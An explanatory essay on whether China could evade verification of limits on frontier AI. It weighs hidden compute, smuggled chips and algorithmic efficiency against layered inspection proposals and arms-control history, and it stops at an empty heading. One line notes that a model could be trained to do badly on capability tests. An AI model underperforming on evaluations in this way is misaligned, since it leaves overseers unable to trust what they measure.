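# Could China hide AI development from verifiers? Hidden compute and algorithmic efficiency as objections to verified limits on frontier AI

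## What a verifier would have to check

Verified limits on frontier AI are proposed agreements under which governments, above all the United States and China, would restrict the most capable AI systems and let each other check that they were doing so. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models at least as capable as today's best. No such agreement exists. Whether one could work depends largely on verification, which means gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping its word. In the American debate, most of the doubt is about China. Verification skeptics argue that China could train forbidden models in secret data centers, on smuggled chips, or with better methods that leave no outward trace, so a limit is not worth signing. Verification advocates answer that cheating only has to be detected before it matters, and that governments could detect it that early if they funded the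 means to do so.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. A program gives the model a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program slightly adjusts the parameters in a way that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. The model's capability depends on its training data, the algorithms (the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting its parameters), and compute (the amount of computation used in training).

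The unit of that work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

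Compute and algorithms can partly substitute for each other. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods and data improve. If a lab once needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and now needs 10^24, its algorithmic efficiency on that test has tripled, which helps it about as much as tripling its chips would have. How fast algorithmic efficiency rises is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

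Compute is much easier for a verifier to check than data or algorithms. Data and algorithms can be copied in moments, and an engineer can carry a better training method to a new employer without writing anything down. Compute needs chips, buildings and electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for starting with compute. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easier to notice than files. One state can withhold chips from another, and inspectors can count them. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. This last reason is weaker than the others because China is trying to build its own chip industry.

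The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the field uses as a standard for comparison, can perform about 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training. In a real run it manages perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over ninety days. A run of 10^25 FLOP in that time therefore takes some 3,200 chips, and a run of 10^26 takes 32,000. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the larger run draws about 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 or so American homes. A slower run needs fewer chips, so a developer willing to wait nine or ten months could do the 10^25 run on a thousand.

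Countries hold a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's older A100 does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so 3,000 A100s make roughly 1,000 H100e. The unit is crude because it ignores memory. The newer H200 counts as one H100e because it does arithmetic no faster than an H100, but it has more memory and is better for running a finished model.

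An actor's compute stock is all the AI chips it holds. A stock of 100,000 H100e could deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. Its owner might use that for one training run, for thirty runs of 10^25 FLOP each, or for answering customers' questions, and a count of the chips would be the same in each case.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule restricts or forbids a training run, or requires the developer to report it. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that carries systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission.

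### Kinds of limit

Proposals differ in what they would hold down, and this decides what a verifier has to see.

A cap on single training runs forbids any run above a compute threshold. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on compute. To check a cap on runs, a verifier must see how much compute each large run consumed and tell whether several modest jobs were parts of one large run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system that would help. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before granting access. That seems workable for private firms renting chips from other private firms. It offers much less against a covert project, meaning a secret, state-backed effort to develop forbidden AI, because the state would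 also control the supplier. A cap on training runs also doesn't cover the compute used to run a model after training, even though models often solve more problems when given longer to work on them.

A cap on chips limits the compute stock directly, while a register only requires each side to list its chips, where they are and who holds them. For either one, the verifier must be able to count chips when they leave factories, while they are installed in racks and when they are scrapped. It doesn't need to know what any chip is computing, so developers would have fewer secrets to protect from inspectors. But hospitals and banks run their AI on the same kinds of chip, so a cap low enough to rule out frontier training would limit them too.

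A ceiling on capability would forbid models that can do certain things, such as design a pathogen or carry out AI research unaided, however little compute went into them. This kind of limit comes closest to what people fear, but it is harder to check. The verifier would need access to the models themselves, including any that a developer never releases, and a way to measure what they can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for reading the inner workings of frontier models inadequate for verifying them to another party. Inspectors would have to rely on testing behavior instead, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

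Finally, a ban on certain research would target work that makes models better or cheaper to train. A verifier would have to see what researchers are working on and which experiments they run. Many such experiments need few chips, so the verifier would lack most of the physical evidence that helps with the other limits.

### Declared sites, undeclared sites and enforcement

A declared facility is one that a government has disclosed to the other party, or to an inspectorate, under the agreement. Inspectors know where it is and have some right of access, but they still have to check whether the chips there are doing what their owner says. This is called chip-use verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several methods: human auditors, software that leaves records difficult to falsify, measuring devices in or on the hardware, and legal protection for employees who report what they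 know. All of them could expose sensitive information about the inspected state. Even the location and capacity of a data center can reveal strategic information, and the more a method reveals, the more reason a government has to refuse it.

To check an undeclared facility, a verifier must first learn that it exists. The verifier relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence tools, as well as discrepancies in chip accounts and people willing to talk. A verifier that succeeds at declared sites may still miss undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear installations while Iraq pursued a bomb through undeclared work.

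Verification ends with a finding on whether a party has complied. Anything a government then does about a breach, such as imposing sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or resuming its own training runs, is enforcement. People often confuse the two. The objection that China would cheat and Washington would know but do nothing is about enforcement, and no inspection technology could resolve it. Some proposed hardware could serve both purposes, by blocking a forbidden computation as well as reporting it.

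### Who the hawks are

In American politics, a China hawk is someone who sees China under Communist Party rule as the United States' chief adversary and prefers pressure (export controls, military strength, restrictions on investment) to accommodation. Both parties have hawks. Many are verification skeptics, but a hawk need not be one, since a person who expects Beijing to cheat has more reason than most to want inspections. Ronald Reagan, who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, signed a missile treaty with Moscow in 1987 that provided for on-site inspections.

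Some hawks already trust tools that a verifier would use. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a prominent hawk, introduced a bill that would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported. Cotton wanted to enforce export controls and was not endorsing a treaty, but his bill assumes that such checks can work.

Not all the skeptics are hawks, and experts disagree about the engineering regardless of their views on China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for chips with built-in verification fit for use between states. The optimists thought these chips could reach production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it could not be done at all.

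### Where the talks stand

So far, the Chinese and U.S. governments have agreed to hold a dialogue about AI. They agreed to this during President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September led to two agreements on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which each side could contact the other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about machines far beyond human ability. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two agreements but calls the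 technology AI. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define an incident. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance."

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, outlining part of the American agenda in a November 10 speech, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That could one day be groundwork for a ceiling on capability, but for now it commits neither government to test anything or to show the other its results. The report also said that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead. That objection differs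 from the skeptics', and better verification would not remove it. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

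Bessent described the most definite outcome the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent.

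Neither meeting produced a verified limit on AI development. The September announcements include no cap on training runs or capability, no register of chips and no right to inspect, and the incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own incidents. The Shenzhen understanding limits the use of AI in war, but neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking it would require looking inside another country's military command, and counting chips would not help. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

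## The case that cheating could not be seen

Most of the American writers who doubt verification object to the binding limit that might follow talks like these, not to the talks themselves. They think the United States would keep to the limit and China would not. Three publications made that case in 2026. None covers the engineering in much depth, so the strongest version of the case has to combine all three with some evidence from officials who were arguing about export controls.

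### Three skeptics and some politicians

Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement on AI safety would be "impossible to verify." He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. But he gives no reasons for the claim, and most of his article is about leverage. He puts China eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, Beijing would then want a deal that restrained American systems, and would probably comply, fearing that superior American models would detect any cheating.

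If a wider lead would let Washington detect a breach, verification is "impossible" only for now. McGuire doesn't explain what the better models would look for. Presumably they would sift satellite images, intercepts and purchasing records faster than human analysts can, which would improve national technical means.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, published *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything," a week before the same summit. On verification, it argues that counting a model's parameters reveals little about what the model can do, and that a research program that kept a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. Diplomats in the 1920s could limit battleships by the ton, but R Street sees no equivalent measure for AI. It would welcome a crisis hotline and voluntary norms, since neither holds American companies back.

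American policy has so far largely followed this advice. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls stayed out of the discussion, as McGuire had urged.

The most sweeping of the three is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank. It calls meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but a single AI model could draft legal briefs, write phishing emails and design proteins in one day without changing an inspector's inventory. They say states compete over chip time, trained models,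 engineers and electricity, none of which can be inspected or capped. The passage has no footnotes, although the paper has 43. Dodge and Hochberg say the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage, based on a conversation with one of them.

Politicians have been vaguer. On the eve of the summit, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to five senior officials that supporters of arms control with China ignore "difficulties in monitoring and compliance compared to nuclear arms control agreements" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He did not name the difficulties or mention hidden data centers, smuggled chips or algorithms. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the news site Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected any dialogue to involve intellectual property theft.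 AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States might pause frontier development, he replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That concern is as much a reason to want verification as to doubt it.

The most specific account of Chinese methods comes from Feith (2026), a former senior official at the National Security Council. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he described smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centers, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He was arguing for tighter export controls and did not discuss treaties. One of the bills he endorsed would make chipmakers add technical measures to detect diversion, so he evidently thinks such measures can work.

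### The argument, premise by premise

The skeptics' case has four premises: a limit is worth signing only if each side would see a serious breach by the other in time to respond; China could hide chips and data centers; it could make its models more capable without any outward sign; and a cheater would gain a decisive advantage.

Verification advocates accept the first premise too, so the disagreement is over what counts as "serious" and "in time." McGuire, who regards AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, writes that their capability is doubling every four months. At that rate, a breach that went unnoticed for a year would allow three doublings, or an eightfold gain, while one caught after four months would allow only one doubling. This probably overstates the danger, since the rate describes companies that keep adding chips, and a covert project with a fixed stock of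 chips would progress more slowly.

Banks makes an exception for policies that the United States should adopt alone for its own security. He would engage Beijing on those even knowing that China might cheat. For example, if Washington wanted its labs to test whether each new model could help someone make bioweapons anyway, it would lose nothing by seeking the same promise from Beijing, even if it couldn't check whether China kept it.

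The skeptics have real evidence on hidden chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would end up. They also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Feith adds an independent estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

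Chips do reach China in violation of American rules. But those rules gave nobody the right to enter a Chinese data center and ask where the servers came from. Many proposed agreements would create that kind of access. A count of chips inside China would miss the rented chips, but those are in places such as Malaysia and Virginia, where an American inspector would have an easier time.

The claim that China could hide data centers has much less support. McGuire, R Street and Dodge and Hochberg never argue that China could conceal a site big enough to matter. Smuggled chips must be running at undisclosed locations, but that doesn't show that a large site could escape a foreign intelligence service that was looking for it. The skeptics' own figures are also evidence against the claim, at least for now. McGuire says China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American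 firms this year. If so, a large covert project would have to run mostly on foreign chips, which leave sales records. This could change as China's chip industry grows. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's chokepoints, such as its control of chipmaking tools, have a half-life of five to ten years.

The premise about invisible progress matters most, because satellites can't detect a better training method. R Street is right that parameter counts are a poor guide to capability, and small recent models often beat much larger old ones. But the main proposals would count chips or training compute instead. Chips are a fair equivalent of warship tonnage, which was also an imperfect measure because naval architects kept finding ways to get more fighting power out of each ton. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data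 centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. According to the report, governments could begin this immediately if inspectors had access.

The skeptics' better argument is that AI developers get more out of each chip much faster than naval architects did out of each ton. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and a lab's methods then become three times as efficient. A run at the cap now achieves what used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while inspectors count the same number of chips. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can have a similar effect. McGuire and Feith both accuse Chinese labs of it, and Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, almost certainly trained its R1 model this way on Western models. These accounts give reason to think that capability can rise without inspectors seeing it, but they don't show by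 how much, because none of them estimates the compute that distillation saved.

Their other examples apply to only some kinds of limit. The model that writes briefs and phishing emails would be a problem for a treaty that banned certain uses of AI, but a cap on training runs would have applied months earlier, while the model was being trained. Likewise, if legal and illegal research look alike, that is a serious objection to a ban on research but almost irrelevant to a register of chips.

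Banks describes how a country could gain a decisive advantage. An AI system that outperformed humans at AI research could help build a better successor, and so on, so the first country to have one might pull ahead permanently. This is a forecast, though many researchers take it seriously. The skeptics give no reason to think that a covert project would get that far. By their own account China is badly short of chips, and a hidden project would have only some of the chips China has. But the agreement would also hold back the United States, so even a slow covert project could overtake it. Whether cheating could give China a decisive advantage therefore depends on how many chips it could hide and for how long.

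### Impossible, or not good enough

The claim that verification is impossible is a strong one, because it means no inspectorate, however much access it had, could detect serious cheating on any limit worth having. One workable method would refute it. Counting chips at declared sites comes close for a cap or register, though it does not cover undeclared sites.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that the checks both governments would tolerate might not give either of them enough confidence. Banks's comparison with nuclear arms control is a claim of this kind. Dodge and Hochberg remark that proprietary models make effective verification impossible, but a company can open a proprietary model to inspectors if it chooses, so a generous reading is that they are making this weaker claim too. Better technology helps by letting inspectors check compliance while learning less about everything else,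 but it can't settle how much inspection Beijing or American labs would accept.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a version of this argument in 1963. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. A complete ban required inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without inspections, and they went on testing underground for decades. McGuire counts that treaty among the first substantive results of American-Soviet arms control. Someone who holds the weaker claim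 about AI could accept a similar deal, limited to what both sides can detect, if what it left out was not too dangerous.

Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Communist Party would ignore rules that American firms obeyed, and McGuire believes that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. They may be right, but a wish to cheat doesn't show that China could do so unseen, and it makes good verification more necessary. Someone can share their view of Beijing and still be open to a verified agreement. Beall (2025), in testimony to a House committee, promised that America would outcompete China commercially and militarily, then said that a deal on superintelligence might be possible with "appropriate verification measures".

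Other opponents of a slowdown raise objections that even perfect verification would not resolve. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, saw the leading labs' call for a slowdown as a bid to shut out newer rivals.

### The naval and bioweapons treaties

The R Street Institute cites two treaties as historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built as it liked, after the others had spent a decade planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest bioweapons programs in history. R Street says both treaties failed because compliance was hard to verify and countries had little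 to lose by defecting.

Neither treaty provided for inspections, so neither is evidence of how an agreement with inspectors would fare. The naval case is also an odd choice because Japan left openly, after giving the two years' notice the treaty required. There was some secret cheating on tonnage, and one instance was discovered by accident. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs, where the British worked out that she was about a tenth over the limit, but they let the matter drop. An inspector with a right to visit dockyards could have found the same thing, but could not have made the British government act on it.

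The naval treaty does illustrate the danger of breakout, in which a party leaves legally and races ahead before the others can recover. How serious this would be for AI would depend on the type of limit. If a treaty capped training runs but let both sides keep their chips, the United States could restart large runs soon after China left, and would have more chips than China to run them on. If the treaty had made both sides scrap their chips, rebuilding would take much longer, as it did with battleships.

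The bioweapons convention is a better analogy for secret cheating. It gave members no right to inspect one another. A suspicious government could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States publicly raised suspicions after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, so R Street goes slightly too far in saying that the other parties never saw the violation coming. But the scale of the Soviet bioweapons program became clear only after a senior Soviet scientist defected a decade later.

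Iraq, which R Street lists among the violators, offers some evidence on whether inspectors would have done better. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had sweeping rights of access there. By 1995 they had established that Iraq had imported many tons of bacterial growth medium that it couldn't account for, and Iraq then admitted to an offensive bioweapons program. This supports the advocates' case, since tracking a physical input exposed a secret program, and chips are easier to count than growth medium. But it also supports the skeptics' case, since the work took four years and Iraq had to accept the inspections because it had lost a war.

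American officials made the weaker claim about verification in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the bioweapons convention. They argued that the system would not catch cheaters and that inspections in their own country would put biodefense and commercial secrets at risk.

Dodge and Hochberg use different historical examples. They write that Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles were known at the time, but the other powers lacked the will to punish them. Allied inspectors had worked in Germany for much of the 1920s. This failure of enforcement is a warning against assuming that detection is enough. As evidence of the poor Soviet and Russian record on arms control, they cite a State Department report on violations. The department could report those violations only because the United States had detected them, though a list of known breaches can't show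 how many went unnoticed.

Agreements with inspections are a fairer test, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) looks to them for lessons on AI. It recommends, among other things, starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that relies heavily on verification, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The bioweapons precedent is a bigger problem for the restrictions on research than for the limits on training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses tens of thousands of chips and is nothing like a small laboratory with a fermenter, but a dozen researchers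 trying out a better training method on a few racks of chips are much more like one.

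## The case that cheating could be caught in time

Verification advocates say inspectors must find any breach large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. They don't claim that inspectors would find every chip. Nuclear inspectors have worked to a similar standard since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programs, aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For plutonium that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency aims to notice the loss of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

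George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, defended the 1987 missile treaty with Moscow in the same spirit. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he testified in 1988, but he thought the treaty's successive layers of procedures were good enough. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, quotes his testimony and adds that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

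For a limit on AI training, "in time" mostly means before the training run ends. As Daley points out, a government that learns of a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it has had no warning. Nobody can recall the copies. So the time needed to notice a breach, confirm it and respond must add up to less than the length of the run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s about ninety days, which leaves little time to act. The same run would take 3,200 H100s two and a half years. The smaller cluster would be harder to spot, but inspectors would have many more chances to find it, so a sensible cheater would look for a size somewhere in between.

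### Declared and undeclared computing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues turn this standard into a plan. They consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Policing anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary data centers and even home computers. They note that governments could set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already nearing that scale in early 2025.

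Their plan borrows a distinction from the IAEA, which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. To check correctness, a verifier must establish that a developer did the training it declared and that this training obeyed the rules. To check completeness, the verifier must establish that chips in known data centers ran no large undeclared jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips, whether in one building or spread across many.

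If all four things are true, no large violation has taken place. But a cheater needs to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the easiest, so the chance of catching a breach is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. A cheater could also combine small violations, for example by stealing time on 3,000 declared chips and hiding another 3,000. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest making each check sensitive to half the amount that the whole agreement is meant to catch.

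A cap on the compute stock needs fewer checks than some other agreements, because the verifier only has to rule out undeclared chips. Verification then depends entirely on proving a negative. Harack and colleagues explain that this is hard because a state has nothing it can produce to show that it has no secret data center.

Inspectors could limit hidden computing power by accounting for a country's chips, since a chip they have accounted for can't be running in a secret building. The more chips they account for, the smaller any violation could be. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly verifies 80 percent of a country's hardware, and say that whether the other 20 percent matters depends on the political purpose of the agreement. In a country with a million H100e, that 20 percent would be 200,000 H100e, enough for 6 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. A run of 10^25 FLOP in that time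 would need only 3,200, so inspectors would have to account for 99.7 percent of the hardware to rule it out. They would also need to know the true total, and secret chip production could make their figure wrong.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, fully built, could perform all four checks on its own, so the failure of one would not end the agreement.

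| Layer | How it could reveal a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they compute | Flaws are hard to repair after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use don't match the declared work | Small diversions fit inside the margin of error |
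| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Few employees may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors notice inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors can be attached only to data centers that have been found. For undeclared sites, those two layers would instead rely on tracking chips from the factory onward and on tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could put a data center underground or disguise it.

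Several weak layers of detection can together work fairly well. Suppose that each of six layers has only a 30 percent chance of catching a particular breach, and that the layers succeed or fail independently. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent, so together they catch it about 88 percent of the time.

The chance of detection might also be high enough to deter cheating. Let p be the chance of getting caught, G what a cheater gains by escaping detection, and L what it loses if caught. Cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. With a single layer and p at 30 percent, the gain has to be only more than 0.43 times the loss, but with all six layers it has to be more than about 7.5 times the loss. A skeptic who thinks secret AI development could bring a decisive and permanent advantage may reply that the gain is larger than that. The loss depends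 on whether other governments would punish the cheater.

The 88 percent also depends heavily on assuming that the six layers are independent, when in fact they share weaknesses. Whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies all work less well against a small, loyal team whose members each know only their own part. If a team that escaped one of these three staff-based layers always escaped the others, the three together would catch no more than one would alone, and the combined figure would fall to 76 percent. The three technical layers all rely on hardware that a capable state might tamper with. If evading one of them also always meant evading the other two, the figure would fall to 51 percent.

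A hidden site could be even harder to detect. Chips smuggled in before an agreement took effect might have no built-in lock and no ownership record, so the technical layers would be of little use. The staff-based layers alone would catch the breach 66 percent of the time if they were independent and 30 percent if they were not. Because a cheater would choose the site least likely to be caught, an 88 percent chance of detection at declared sites would then not matter.

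Layers can also strengthen one another. A state would need specialists to defeat the hardware, and any of them might talk. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that were very good at breaking into hardware. More people know about an ordinary AI project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. But AI is taking over more of this work, so a future covert project might need far fewer people. If developers learned to train models across thousands of consumer devices, the chip-based layers would not detect it, though Baker and colleagues expect that such a network would involve many accomplices.

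Checking more often shortens the delay before detection, but the cost rises roughly in proportion. It might also raise the chance of detection. If each round of checks had an independent 30 percent chance of success, four rounds in a year would have a 76 percent chance of at least one success. Rounds of random chip sampling are close to independent, but repeated searches for hidden buildings are not, because a building hidden well enough to escape one search will probably escape the next.

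### What five years of work could achieve

Harack and colleagues tried to make their conclusions robust by assuming that verification would be difficult. They assumed that developers could spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that secret work. With the first two assumptions, they accept much of what skeptics say about dispersed computing and invisible progress. Under these assumptions, rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

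On those assumptions, they judged in 2025 that no one could yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They thought states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. States could also verify transfers of AI chips or of knowledge about risks, if the sender accepted that the recipient might misuse them. They rated a joint system for detecting AI emergencies as a "maybe" in five years. They were least optimistic about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, expecting only limited verification even then, because weapons move around and armies guard their secrets. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on military AI is closest to this last group.

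For data centers, Harack and colleagues propose that the inspected country's equipment produce sealed digital records of its computations. A jointly secured data center on neutral ground would later check the full data against those records without showing the data to either government. One version would use security features that some AI chips already have, and another would put new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but that new features inside the chips would take years to spread.

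All of this requires the inspected country to cooperate. Without that cooperation, intelligence agencies can learn the general features of a rival's program, such as its investment in chips and power, but Harack and colleagues don't think the agencies can reliably learn what every data center is computing. On this point the researchers agree with the skeptics. They rely mainly on intelligence and chip accounting to detect undeclared sites, so their optimism about data centers applies most clearly to sites inspectors can enter.

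The Oxford and RAND studies also disagree about which methods to trust. Harack and colleagues consider whistleblowers and interviews too unreliable to support an agreement on their own, while Baker and colleagues count them as two of six layers and among the few that governments could use at short notice. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the security features in current AI chips, and one version of the Oxford proposal depends on those features. The two studies are not fully independent evidence, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both. Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty on superintelligence, also worked on the Oxford study.

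### How much doubt a government will accept

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, concludes from the test-ban talks of 1963 that even if engineers could measure the true chance of detection, they couldn't say whether it was high enough. In those talks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than seismologists' calculations.

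Nobody doubted that a state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but this did not settle whether a complete test ban could be verified. Opponents of a ban made assumptions about the geology and the digging that most favored a cheater, and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, about how large an undeclared run a system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. Anyone who can present each imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable will have the advantage.

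Daley also doubts that better technology will always make agreement easier. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in monitoring data may also be able to work out a lab's schedule or how fast a country could mobilize its chips. The inspected country would then restrict the data, the other side would be less sure of compliance, and its politicians would demand more access. This seems a real danger for any method that collects detailed records, but less so for a simple count of chips. Daley recommends designing monitoring so that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected and kept.

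The agreement Daley analyzes is more modest than a cap. Each side could keep training large models but would have to declare runs above a threshold and let the other side monitor them. He thinks this could appeal to both governments if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent. If the leader did expect that, it would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Since the United States leads, his argument is at least as relevant to whether it would accept such an agreement as to whether China would be honest.

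Daley wants experts from both sides to test verification methods together before their governments take up fixed positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests, a pace he thinks is far too slow for AI. A modest start came on November 24, when the Safe AI Forum, an organization that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a joint US–Chinese paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country could check, and groups the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities. The paper shows that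 researchers in the two countries can work on the problem together, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

### What the advocates concede

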